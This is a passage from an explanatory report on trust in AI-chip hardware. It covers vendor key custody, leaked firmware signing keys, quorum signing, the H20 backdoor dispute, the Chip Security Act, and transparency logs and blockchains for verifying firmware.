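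Neither provisioning method stops the vendor's certificate authority from certifying a key that has never been in a chip. Someone who controlled the certifying computer could generate a key on a laptop and certify it as an H100's key. Reports signed with this key would pass every cryptographic check. An auditor might notice that there were more certificates than chips, but only with reliable counts of both.

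### What Intel keeps and what NVIDIA has disclosed

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which predates TDX, protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine. Each SGX processor has two root secrets in its fuses. The root seal key protects data that a program stores on the machine, and the root provisioning key supports attestation.

Intel says it generates root seal keys at random during manufacture and removes all traces of them from its systems after burning them into the processors. But it keeps copies of the provisioning keys in an HSM in a protected data centre, according to older documentation described in heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*.

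The technical note *remote attestation* explains what the copies are for. Under SGX's original scheme, a processor derives a provisioning key from its root key and the security version of its software:

provisioning key = KDF(root provisioning key, security version)

It sends Intel a hash of this key, encrypted so that only Intel can read it. Intel uses the hash to tell whether it has provisioned the processor before. An offline Intel facility holds all the root provisioning keys and can repeat the calculation for every processor, so it can prepare a challenge that depends on the expected security version.

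This arrangement lets Intel recognise a processor again after an update changes its derived keys. But someone who controlled the facility could probably impersonate any of these processors to Intel's servers. The seal keys do not carry this risk if Intel erased every copy. Customers cannot check that it did, because a processor behaves the same whether or not a copy of its key exists elsewhere.

The newer attestation scheme is less clear. heise online describes the key that Intel certifies as derived from both root secrets. If so, Intel could not reproduce it from its stored provisioning keys alone. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Intel no longer publishes documentation on the root provisioning key.

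An attacker could also get a copy of the keys from the chip itself. SC Media's *Intel claps back at report of SGX key theft* reports that researchers at Positive Technologies said they had extracted both root secrets from Intel processors through physical access. Intel played down the danger. As with TEE.fail, the machine's owner is best placed to carry out such an attack.

Less is public about NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues describe a unique identity key "burned into the key fuse during silicon manufacturing". According to NVIDIA's patents, only the SEC2 processor can read it. The key could have been generated on the chip or injected from outside. NVIDIA does not seem to have published a statement like Intel's about which copies it keeps or erases, so a cautious relying party has to assume that NVIDIA or a contractor may have copies. This matters mostly to a government that fears another government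 could obtain any such copies.

### When a signing key leaks or the check fails

To release firmware, engineers build an image, reviewers approve it, and a signing service sends its hash to an HSM, which returns a signature. Proofs about HSMs can show that this last step does not leak the key, but not that the image is harmless, because the HSM receives only a hash. An attacker who altered the image between review and signing could get a genuine signature without access to the key.

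If the signing key itself leaks, the damage depends on decisions made before the chip left the factory. In 2023, criminals stole data from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and published it. The security company Binarly found firmware signing keys for 57 products in the data, and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard is a form of secure boot in which fuses in the computer's chipset hold a hash of the manufacturer's key. MSI could not change those fuses on computers it had already sold, so the chips would keep accepting the stolen keys.

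A chip can avoid this if it accepts several keys from the start and has a fuse to disable each one. If a thief obtains the first key, the vendor signs an update with the second, and the update burns the first key's fuse. The owner still has to install the update, and an owner who wants to run unauthorised firmware on a smuggled chip has a strong reason not to.

The version checks described earlier don't protect against a stolen key, because the thief can give a malicious image any version number. If the chip stores the highest version it has accepted, an image labelled version 99 would also make it refuse the genuine version 8. Attestation offers better protection, because the malicious image's hash won't match the vendor's reference values, provided the code that takes the measurement is still intact.

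A vendor can also lose control of its chips even if its signing key stays secret. In early 2025, Google researchers and AMD disclosed CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in how AMD processors check updates to their microcode, the low-level code that carries out some instructions. Each update contains an RSA public key, and the processor compares a short value computed from that key with a value stored in the chip. AMD computed the value with AES-CMAC, a keyed checksum that is secure only while its own key is secret. Every processor contained that key, and AMD had used an example key published by NIST.

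Anyone who knows the key can construct different inputs with the same checksum, as with the toy hash in the first section. The researchers made an RSA key pair whose public key had the same checksum as AMD's, then used it to sign their own microcode. In their demonstration, the microcode made the processor's random number instruction return 4 every time. The attack requires administrator access to the server, but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers even from someone with that access. AMD has since released updates with a stronger check.

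The attack did not require AMD's private key. A proof that the microcode loader followed its specification might not have exposed the flaw, because the mistake was the choice of AES-CMAC. Finding it would have required checking whether AES-CMAC had the properties of a hash function.

### Three custodians out of five

A company can require several custodians to approve each use of a signing key, which limits what one dishonest or careless employee can do. A 3-of-5 rule, for example, requires approval from any three of five custodians.

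One way to enforce the rule is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir invented in 1979. Suppose the secret is 42 and all results are remainders after division by 97. The company picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and calculates

f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x²

for x from 1 to 5. The five custodians receive the results, which are 50, 64, 84, 13 and 45. The first three can recover the secret together:

3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42

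The first two alone learn nothing, since each of the 97 possible secrets fits the numbers 50 and 64 with some value for the third share. The weakness of the scheme is that the whole secret exists in one place once three custodians combine their shares. A company can instead leave the key in an HSM and program it to count approvals:

Signs(b) ⇒ at least three different custodians approved b

Here b is the firmware image. Without the word "different", one custodian could approve an image three times. If the approvals did not name b, the custodians could approve one image while the HSM signed another. The company also needs a rule for changing the list of custodians, or an administrator could replace three of them and sign alone. All of these requirements are precise statements about a program, and engineers can prove them.

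The benefit of the rule depends on how likely the custodians are to fail together. Suppose an attacker who tries to bribe, deceive or hack them has a 5 per cent chance of success with each one, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three custodians from five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five. The chance of controlling at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

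or about 0.12 per cent. The company must also be able to sign when custodians are ill or have lost their cards. The table assumes that each custodian also has an independent 5 per cent chance of being unavailable.

| Approvals required | Chance that the attacker can sign | Chance that the company cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
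| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

These figures are valid only if the custodians fail independently. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a single event that gives an attacker control of all five, the risk under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Adding more custodians of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Such an event could be a flaw in the approval software they all use, or a legal order to the company that employs them. Once a court or government has ordered the company to sign, the 0.12 per cent figure no longer applies, because the custodians no longer decide separately.

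### Ceremonies and their witnesses

Companies usually create their most important keys in a key ceremony, where staff follow a written script in front of witnesses. They might check the HSM's serial number and seals, generate the key, read out a hash of the public half, and seal encrypted backups in numbered bags. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, does this in public for the key at the root of the domain name system. It publishes its scripts and video recordings, and at least three of seven outside volunteers must be present to activate the HSM. AI chip vendors do not seem to do anything comparable.

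Researchers can analyse the script for a key ceremony in much the same way as a protocol such as SPDM. Suppose an employee carries the new public key from the ceremony to the engineers, who put its hash in the boot ROM. If nobody compares the hash in the chip design with the one read out at the ceremony, the employee can substitute another key. A model with one dishonest participant would reveal this attack, and having a second person compare the two hashes would stop it.

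In 2024, Binarly described a problem it called PKfail. American Megatrends had included a test platform key in the firmware it supplied to computer makers. The platform key controls secure boot on a PC. The test key's certificate was marked "DO NOT TRUST", and manufacturers were supposed to replace the key with their own. Many did not, and hundreds of models went on sale with test keys, at least one of which had leaked online. A simple automated check before release could have caught this by comparing each product's key with a list of test keys.

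No such program can show that nobody copied a genuine key. A copy also produces valid signatures, so testing signatures will not reveal it. Evidence that nobody made a copy has to come from witnesses, recordings, unbroken seals and the HSM's logs. Audits can also make it harder for custodians to collude, for example by checking that they work in different departments, but an auditor cannot rule out a private conversation between three of them. A government that distrusts the vendor might reasonably want its own witness in the room.

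### NVIDIA's online services

The vendor's role continues after the chip is in use, through NVIDIA's online services for reference values, certificate status and verdicts. A customer who runs their own verifier depends on NVIDIA much less:

| Check | What the customer needs from NVIDIA |
|---|---|
| The report answers a fresh challenge | Nothing |
| The report's signature matches the chip's certificate | Nothing beyond the certificate |
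| The certificates lead to NVIDIA's root | A root certificate, saved once |
| The measurements match the reference values | A signed file for each version, which the customer can keep |
| NVIDIA has not revoked a certificate | A recent answer from NVIDIA's server |

The last check is the hardest to do offline. A saved answer can be out of date, and a saved reference file does not show whether NVIDIA has since found a flaw in that version. Customers have to decide how old an answer they will accept and what to do if the server is unreachable. Stopping work makes their business depend on NVIDIA's server, while carrying on risks accepting a key that NVIDIA has revoked.

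Intel moved part of the verification work to its customers. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains that SGX applications once needed Intel's attestation service while they were running. Under the newer scheme, a customer can verify reports without a live connection by occasionally downloading certificates and other data. Intel has also described how other organisations can build their own attestation services.

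The online revocation check that Gu and colleagues describe includes the individual GPU's certificate, so NVIDIA can see which chip somebody is checking, when, and from which network address. NVIDIA could also revoke that certificate. The GPU would still run, but any customer who releases data only after a successful check would stop using it. NVIDIA therefore has some power to disable confidential computing remotely, even if its chips contain no hidden switch.

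A dishonest vendor could also give just one customer a special firmware image with its own signed reference file. Other customers might notice if they compared files, which is the idea behind the public logs described in the next section.

### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025, these concerns became part of a public dispute over the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. About two weeks after the US government allowed sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. The regulator asked the company to submit evidence. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that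 tracking and remote shutdown technologies for NVIDIA's chips were mature, and referred to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips.

NVIDIA told Tang that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that any such function would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in 1993 that gave officials a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the built-in access made people distrust it. NVIDIA accepts optional monitoring software that customers control, but opposes hardware controls that customers cannot switch off.

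The regulator's public case was weak. The statements reported at the time included no technical findings about the H20, and even if the technology was mature, that did not show the chip contained it. NVIDIA's reply did not give outsiders a way to check either. Its argument about the dangers of backdoors explains why the company would not want one but cannot show that the chip has none, particularly if a government could order the company to add one. The post recommends "independent validation", but the GPU's firmware and circuit design remain closed.

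NVIDIA could offer more than a denial without publishing everything. In 2003 Microsoft set up a programme that let governments, including China's, examine Windows source code under controlled conditions. Chinese experts could examine GPU firmware source code in a similar way, rebuild the image and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. This would cover only one version, so they would have to repeat the work for each update. They would also still have to trust the hardware or inspect it by the methods described earlier.

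### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal that worried the Chinese regulator has moved close to becoming law. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). Its supporters then sought to include it in the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, July 2026). In July, Beijing denounced the bill's chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

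In early December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week, so the requirements were not yet law.

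Earlier versions of the Act show what tracking might involve. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, and location checks using timed messages. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed an amendment that begins with a government assessment of possible mechanisms. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March version requires only "periodic" audits, and only if the Commerce Department chooses that option. Owners who can predict an audit can move smuggled chips beforehand, so random visits would be more useful.

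For the timed messages, a trusted server sends a random number, the chip signs it with its identity key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. A chip in Shanghai could not pass as one in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, because its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds. The test still fails if someone in Singapore has a copy of the chip's key, or if the owner disconnects the chip, although the missing reply might prompt an inspection.

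Industry groups object on two grounds, feasibility and trust. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that prototypes already work on H100 chips and that NVIDIA has said location-checking software is technically feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, NVIDIA's representatives said in private discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

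A working prototype is good evidence that a chip can answer a timed message. It is weaker evidence that the system would hold up against smugglers with physical access and plenty of time, so the industry is right that this needs testing. The Action Fund objects that nobody could meet a requirement to validate the system at global scale before deploying it. A limited deployment, with people paid to try to defeat it, would be a sensible way to test the system without that requirement.

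The argument about trust is harder to answer. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that a mandate would give the impression of growing US government control over American AI technology. The H20 dispute supports this, as Chinese officials cited the lawmakers' proposals before Congress had passed any of them. An open mechanism that only signs a random number would be easier to defend than a secret one, because outsiders could verify that it does nothing else. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to go further, with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, verified before a chip could connect. This would be close to the kind of control that NVIDIA says its chips should never have.

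### What a treaty would need

Attestation would have to do more for an international AI agreement than it does for cloud customers, because the operator might be a state and the vendor might be subject to a rival state's laws. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which is credible because its manufacturer and the investigators who open it are independent of the crew. Sokolov acknowledges that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor, the verifier and the people who manage the keys. The vendor's independence is one of the things rival states dispute.

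The measurements also have to cover more than the firmware and settings that a GPU's report identifies, because a treaty might limit which models a state trains or how much computation it uses. Sokolov tested part of this on a software emulation of a TPM by adding a stand-in for a model's hash to its measurement registers. The verifier detected a changed model, a replayed report and a forged outcome. The test shows that the messages can work together, but not that real hardware would resist a state trying to cheat.

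*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records and rough measurements of electricity use are available now. Counting operations inside a chip still needs research. The H100 already has counters, but they were meant for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to deploy widely.

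Some designs would also create a new signing key. Ansari describes a proposal to spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip to stop it when its licence ran out. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would occupy less than 1 per cent of an H100. Each would check the licence against a public key in permanent memory, so whoever held the private key could decide how much every chip may calculate.

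A quorum could divide that power between states. If two rival states each appointed two of five custodians, a neutral body appointed the fifth, and signing required any three, every quorum would include appointees of at least two parties. A legal order in one state would then not be enough to produce a licence. But this would protect only the licence key, and only if the chip's identity key and hardware were also trustworthy.

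Ansari argues that governance hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment is, because a tamper-proof chip is unrealistic. This seems the better standard for a treaty, because inspectors can then make up for some of the hardware's weaknesses. However, they would need access to the data centres, and commercial attestation was supposed to make that access unnecessary.

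### Residual trust

Residual trust is what a relying party must still believe about the vendor after every available proof and check. For a current NVIDIA GPU, the main items are these:

| Claim | Best available evidence | What is still believed |
|---|---|---|
| Only this chip has its identity key | Descriptions of how NVIDIA fuses the key | That nobody at the vendor or factory kept a copy, and no owner extracted one |
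| The certificate belongs to a real GPU | A chain of signatures to NVIDIA's root | That NVIDIA's authority certified only genuine chips |
| The vendor signs only firmware it has approved | Audits and any proofs about its HSMs | That reviewers were honest and custodians did not collude |
| The chip rejects other firmware | Tests, and NVIDIA's unpublished SPARK proofs | That the check is sound in this chip and no valid key has leaked |
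| The reference values describe safe firmware | NVIDIA's signature on the file | That the firmware has no hidden function or serious flaw |
| The chip's certificate is still good | A recent answer from NVIDIA's server | That NVIDIA would know about a stolen key and report it |
| Nobody can disable or track the chip in secret | NVIDIA's public denial | That the closed firmware and circuits match the denial, and future updates will too |
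| The chip is near a given place | A signed reply within a time limit | That the key has no copy elsewhere and the server measured the time honestly |

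## How public logs and blockchains make records hard to rewrite

A transparency log is a public, append-only list whose operator can't alter or hide entries without leaving evidence. Customers can check this one list to catch a special firmware image given to only some of them, instead of comparing their reference files with one another, which is impractical. A blockchain is a similar list that several parties keep in agreement, so none of them can rewrite it alone.

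### A tree of four firmware hashes

Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. Suppose a vendor has released four firmware images with the measurements 08, 53, 19 and 43. With the toy hash from the first section, the tree looks like this:

```
            30
         /      \
       66        03
      /  \      /  \
    08    53  19    43
```

The value 66 is H(08 53), 03 is H(19 43), and the root at the top, 30, is H(66 03). The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda calls this signed snapshot a checkpoint.

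An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree without listing all the others. For the third image, the operator supplies 43 and 66. A customer who has measured the image as 19 then calculates

H(19 43) = 03, and H(66 03) = 30

and compares the result with the signed root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. The worked example in Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard for logs of this kind, has eight entries and needs three hashes. A million entries need about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, propose the same structure for the parts of an AI system, such as its hardware, model and software libraries, so that a change to one part requires only a few new hashes.

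A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. When the log had two entries, its root was 66. Anyone who saved that value needs one more hash, 03, to check that H(66 03) equals the current root, 30, which means the first two entries are unchanged. If the operator had changed the second measurement from 53 to 55, the current root would be 73. To pass the check, the operator would need a value that, joined to 66, hashes to 73, which is infeasible to find with a real hash function.

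### Different histories for different readers

Inclusion proofs and consistency proofs both depend on a signed root, and a dishonest operator can sign two different roots. Suppose the vendor makes a special image for one customer, with the measurement 77. The vendor shows that customer a log that ends in 77 and has the root 15, while everyone else sees a log that ends in 43 and has the root 30. Both logs are consistent with the old root, 66, and both produce valid inclusion proofs.

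This is called a split view. Apple forbids it in its rules for logs of website certificates, but someone has to compare the two roots to detect a violation. A customer whose internet connection the attacker controls may never be able to do that.

Witnesses make the comparison in advance. A witness is an independent organisation that stores the latest checkpoint it has seen from each log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. A witness that has signed a root of 30 for four entries will not sign a root of 15 for four entries. The customer's software rejects any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. The signatures arrive with the inclusion proof, so the software can check them offline.

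The number of signatures a reader needs depends on what other readers require. Valsorda built a service for looking up people's encryption keys, and its log needs signatures from two of three witnesses. Two different histories would need four signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both. A single dishonest witness could do this while the other two each honestly signed a different history. If a log required three signatures out of ten, two separate groups could sign different histories without any witness being dishonest. Valsorda therefore recommends that monitors of such a log receive signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses, because any eight include at least one of any three.

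If there are n witnesses, customers require c signatures and monitors require m, then a split view needs at least this many dishonest witnesses:

c + m − n

For the key service, this is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If its monitors required all three signatures, the result would be 2.

Witnesses need few resources because they check only hashes. Monitors read the entries instead, and an operator could delay their discovery of a bad entry by showing them an old checkpoint. Valsorda's first version had this weakness, which he fixed by checking the dates on the witnesses' signatures.

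The witness network is still young. Google lists witnesses for development and staging and is preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes test and staging witnesses from another operator, whose production witness is also under construction.

### What a blockchain adds

A witnessed log still has a single operator, who can refuse an entry or shut the log down. A blockchain divides this role among many computers. They group entries into blocks, each containing the hash of the block before it, and follow a consensus protocol to agree on the next block.

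In a permissioned ledger, known members vote on each block, and a common design with seven members requires five votes. Any two groups of five share at least three members, so two dishonest members cannot get conflicting blocks accepted. On a public blockchain, anyone can take part, and influence depends on computing power or on money that participants risk losing if they cheat. Rewriting old blocks is possible in principle but extremely expensive on a large blockchain.

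Some blockchains also run programs that apply rules automatically. For example, a program could record a firmware release only after three of five custodians had signed it, or reject an image that reuses a version number. Such rules control only what enters the record, and the program cannot determine whether an image is safe.

People often confuse public logs with blockchains. Android Authority's *Google's got a new tool for making sure your phone is running* (2026) calls Google's log of Android software "blockchain-like", but only Google writes to the log, and nobody votes on the entries.

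| Record | Who can write | Who can censor | Who can rewrite | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed database | The operator | The operator | The operator | Only someone who kept an old copy |
| Witnessed transparency log | The operator, or people it allows to submit entries | The operator | The operator, but only with help from dishonest witnesses | Honest witnesses and anyone who saved a checkpoint |
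| Permissioned ledger | Approved members | Enough members to block a vote | Enough members acting together | Other members, and outsiders if they can read the ledger |
| Public blockchain | Anyone who pays the fee | Whoever controls most block production, while that lasts | Whoever controls enough computing power or money, at great cost | Anyone who keeps a copy |

The extra independence of a public blockchain comes with fees and delays. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and cautious users wait for six blocks before treating an entry as final, whereas Valsorda's log collects its witness signatures in less than a second. The members of a permissioned ledger avoid most of the blockchain's delay, but they have to agree on who may join, how to update the software and what to do if someone steals a member's key.

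Public records can also reveal more than intended. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an analyst could work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. Hashing an entry does not always hide it. If the entry is a chip's serial number, for example, an outsider can hash every possible serial number and look for a match.

Mistakes are permanent in both logs and blockchains. The usual remedy is to add a correction, so a reader who finds an entry still has to check for a later one. An old firmware image with a known flaw also keeps its valid inclusion proof forever. A log therefore does not prevent rollback attacks, and verifiers still need a minimum version number.

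A company can regularly publish the root of an ordinary log on a blockchain. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft that expired in July, recommends this as protection against an operator who rebuilds the whole log with altered entries. One small blockchain entry a day could cover any number of firmware releases. But the operator could publish two roots on the same day, so readers also need a rule for deciding which one counts.

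A witnessed log is probably enough for one vendor's firmware, because only the vendor should be adding releases. A blockchain makes more sense when several parties who distrust each other need to add entries, such as rival states recording inspections under a treaty.

### A special image for one customer

Kamimura distinguishes integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, from completeness, meaning that nobody has left any out. Consistency proofs can show that an entry was removed, but not that the vendor failed to log one in the first place. This matters most when a vendor secretly signs firmware for one customer. NVIDIA's attestation procedure would accept that firmware as genuine.

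With a log, the customer's verifier can impose another condition:

Accepts(report) ⇒ every firmware measurement in the report is in a log checkpoint that enough witnesses have signed

If the vendor leaves the special image out of the log, the verifier rejects the report. If the vendor shows the customer a private version of the log, its checkpoint lacks the necessary signatures. To get the image accepted, the vendor must put it in the public log, where anyone can find it.

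| Does the verifier refuse unlogged firmware? | Does anyone inspect the log? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The vendor leaves the image out, and the attack works |
| No | Yes | The same, because the log contains nothing to find |
| Yes | No | The vendor logs the image, and the attack works, but the evidence remains |
| Yes | Yes | The attack may work briefly, but the vendor is likely to be found out |

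Birkholz and colleagues similarly warn relying parties not to accept signed statements without proof that a trusted log contains them. The customer also has to control the program that checks this proof. If the check runs on the vendor's online service, the vendor can make an exception for one report.

Inspectors need more than a list of hashes, because a monitor who sees the unexpected hash 77 knows only that the vendor has released something. A simple first step is to hash every image the vendor offers for download and look for log entries without a match. Hashing the GPU firmware that comes with NVIDIA's driver would be easy, but NVIDIA does not seem to keep a public log to compare it with.

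A vendor could avoid this kind of detection by giving every customer the same image, with a hidden function that works only on chips with certain serial numbers. The log would then contain one ordinary entry, and someone would have to study the image to find the function. The log also relies on accurate measurements, so it cannot expose a chip whose hardware reports a false hash.

### Logs already in use

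Some deployed systems refuse unlogged software. According to Valsorda, the standard download tool for the programming language Go checks an inclusion proof for every package it fetches, without developers having to do anything.

Apple built the same kind of refusal into Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. In its announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised that its devices would send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also lists "non-targetability" as a design goal, meaning that an attacker should not be able to target particular users without attacking the whole system.

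Apple also publishes the software itself. According to 9to5Mac, the published images include the bootloader and the security processor's firmware in readable form. Apple gave itself up to 90 days to publish an image after it enters the log, so an inspector might see a suspicious hash well before they can examine the code.

The inspections have found problems. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how an outside researcher used Apple's public test environment to find a flaw in the code that sets up these servers. An attacker could have used it to undermine the system's privacy protections, and Apple paid the researcher $150,000. Logging the flawed software did not make it safe, but publishing it gave an outsider the chance to find the flaw.

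In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which makes it much more relevant to AI chips. The new servers use NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the host computer so that outsiders could inspect it.

In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that its transparency requirements will cover every component, starting with the firmware, and that it will publish all the binaries. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in its fleet. For components that could leak users' data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors' roots of trust, so one vendor's stolen key should not be enough to fake a server. Of the deployed systems, this is the closest to a firmware log for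 AI chips. However, Apple said in June that it would phase in the protections over the summer and publish the full security guide later in the year. It did not promise to release the source code of NVIDIA's firmware.

Google's phone logs are more limited because they depend on someone deciding to check. *Pixel Binary Transparency* covers the system images for the Pixel 6 and later phones. Each entry contains a build's name and a hash of its operating-system images. To check a phone, the owner connects it to a computer, reads these two values from the phone and runs a program that verifies the inclusion proof. The phone's running software supplies the hash, so a malicious system could supply the hash of a genuine one. Google also offers a more thorough procedure. It leaves consistency checks to third parties, according to its *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*.

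Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* (2026) extends logging to its production Android apps released after 1 May 2026 and to parts of the operating system that Google updates separately. Google reasons that a signature shows where software came from but not that the company meant to release it. If software signed with a stolen key has no log entry, anyone who checks the log can tell it is not an official release.

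Google at first relied on a hired auditor to check Private AI Compute, its rival to Apple's service. NCC Group (2025) reviewed selected parts, including the cryptography of the transparency log, and its review covers only the version it examined. Google described wider independent verification as a later step.

The recent doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves affect logs too. Google signs the Pixel log's checkpoints with a key on one of these curves, P-256. Anyone who could forge Google's signature could create a false checkpoint, although honest witnesses would still refuse to sign a conflicting history. IPng's witnesses already have keys for ML-DSA as well as for an older scheme.

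### Connecting the binary to its source

A log entry identifies a binary file, but experts prefer to read source code, and most of the proofs described so far are about source code. A build server turns the source code into a binary, using a compiler and a set of libraries. Birkholz and colleagues list several ways to attack this step, including poisoning the compiler and changing the finished file just before release. A dishonest vendor could therefore publish clean source code with a valid proof, then log a binary made from different code.

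Reproducible builds address this problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same bytes. An outsider can then check that

H(Build(source, tools)) = logged hash

Most software needs some work before it passes this test. Build tools often insert the date or a folder name, or process files in an unpredictable order, and any of these can change the binary and therefore its hash. Engineers have to remove this variation. They also have to compare the images without their signatures, because an outsider cannot produce the vendor's signature.

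When the rebuild succeeds, the proof covers the source, the source produces the binary, and the binary's hash appears in both the log and the chip's attestation. The compiler is still a weak point, because if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, they all get the same compromised binary and the hashes match. Rebuilding the compiler with an unrelated one can help expose this. A proof about machine instructions, like the one for the xv6 kernel, avoids the problem because it already covers the binary.

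If a vendor keeps its source code secret and allows only private inspections, like those suggested earlier for the H20, several auditors could sign public statements about whether their rebuilds matched. Outsiders would then not depend on the vendor alone, especially if rival governments chose some of the auditors.

### A common format for signed statements

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), a standards project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), could provide a format for those statements. In the architecture that Birkholz and colleagues describe, an issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature and checks the statement against its own published rules. It then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt containing a signed inclusion proof that anyone can verify offline.

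Different issuers can make statements about the same product. For one firmware image, the vendor might state that it released the image, an auditor might state that a rebuild gave the same hash, and a research group might state that its proof covers the source. A customer could refuse any image without all three statements.

The service does not check whether a statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues note that issuers can make false statements and that registration proves only who made them, so an auditor who never rebuilt the firmware could still get a valid receipt. The architecture requires the service to show everyone the same history but leaves the method open. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional, so a customer worried about split views should check whether the service uses witnesses or another safeguard, such as a consensus protocol. A SCITT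 service can therefore run on a blockchain but does not have to.

The SCITT architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* shows that the programming interface was in final editing in late November and that a format for one type of receipt was due for a decision on 17 December. The page also lists 39 related documents, many of them about recording the actions of AI agents. One document applies SCITT to hardware and cloud computing, and another uses Bitcoin to timestamp records. Both are drafts, which anyone can submit, and the working group has adopted neither.

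## Blockchain records proposed for AI hardware

The logs described so far mostly hold hashes of software. Researchers and companies have also proposed shared records of where a chip came from, who owns it and what it has computed. These records depend much more on the people who write the entries, because nobody can recompute a chip's history the way anyone can hash a firmware file again and compare the result with the log.

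### From the factory to the owner

Researchers at Auburn University and the US National Reconnaissance Office have designed a record that follows electronic parts from design to final use. Zhong, Ebrahim and colleagues, in *A Modular Blockchain Framework for Enabling Supply Chain Provenance*, propose four linked blockchains, each open only to approved members:

| Ledger | Who writes to it | What the entries cover |
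|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designers and owners of licensed circuit blocks | Origin of the design, functional tests, protections against copying and leakage |
| Fabrication | Foundries and their material suppliers | Process, materials, masks and manufacturing tests |
| Component | Designers, foundries, distributors and system builders | Each chip's identifier, its batch and every transfer |
| System | System builders, manufacturers and distributors | Which chips are in which machine, and who receives the machine |

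The ledgers hold only hashes. A foundry, for example, keeps its mask data and test results on its own servers, and an auditor can later ask for the files and check them against the hashes. If the foundry has lost or deleted the files, the auditor has nothing to compare with the hashes.

When a distributor transfers a chip, the ledger records the new owner only after the recipient confirms delivery. Without this rule, a distributor could keep a chip and claim to have sold it. The recipient identifies the chip by a number in its one-time programmable memory or by a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences in manufacturing. Two chips of the same design give different answers to the same challenge, so a PUF is harder to copy than a serial number. However, Zhong and colleagues want manufacturers to collect lists of challenges and correct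 answers, and anyone with such a list could program a counterfeit to give those answers.

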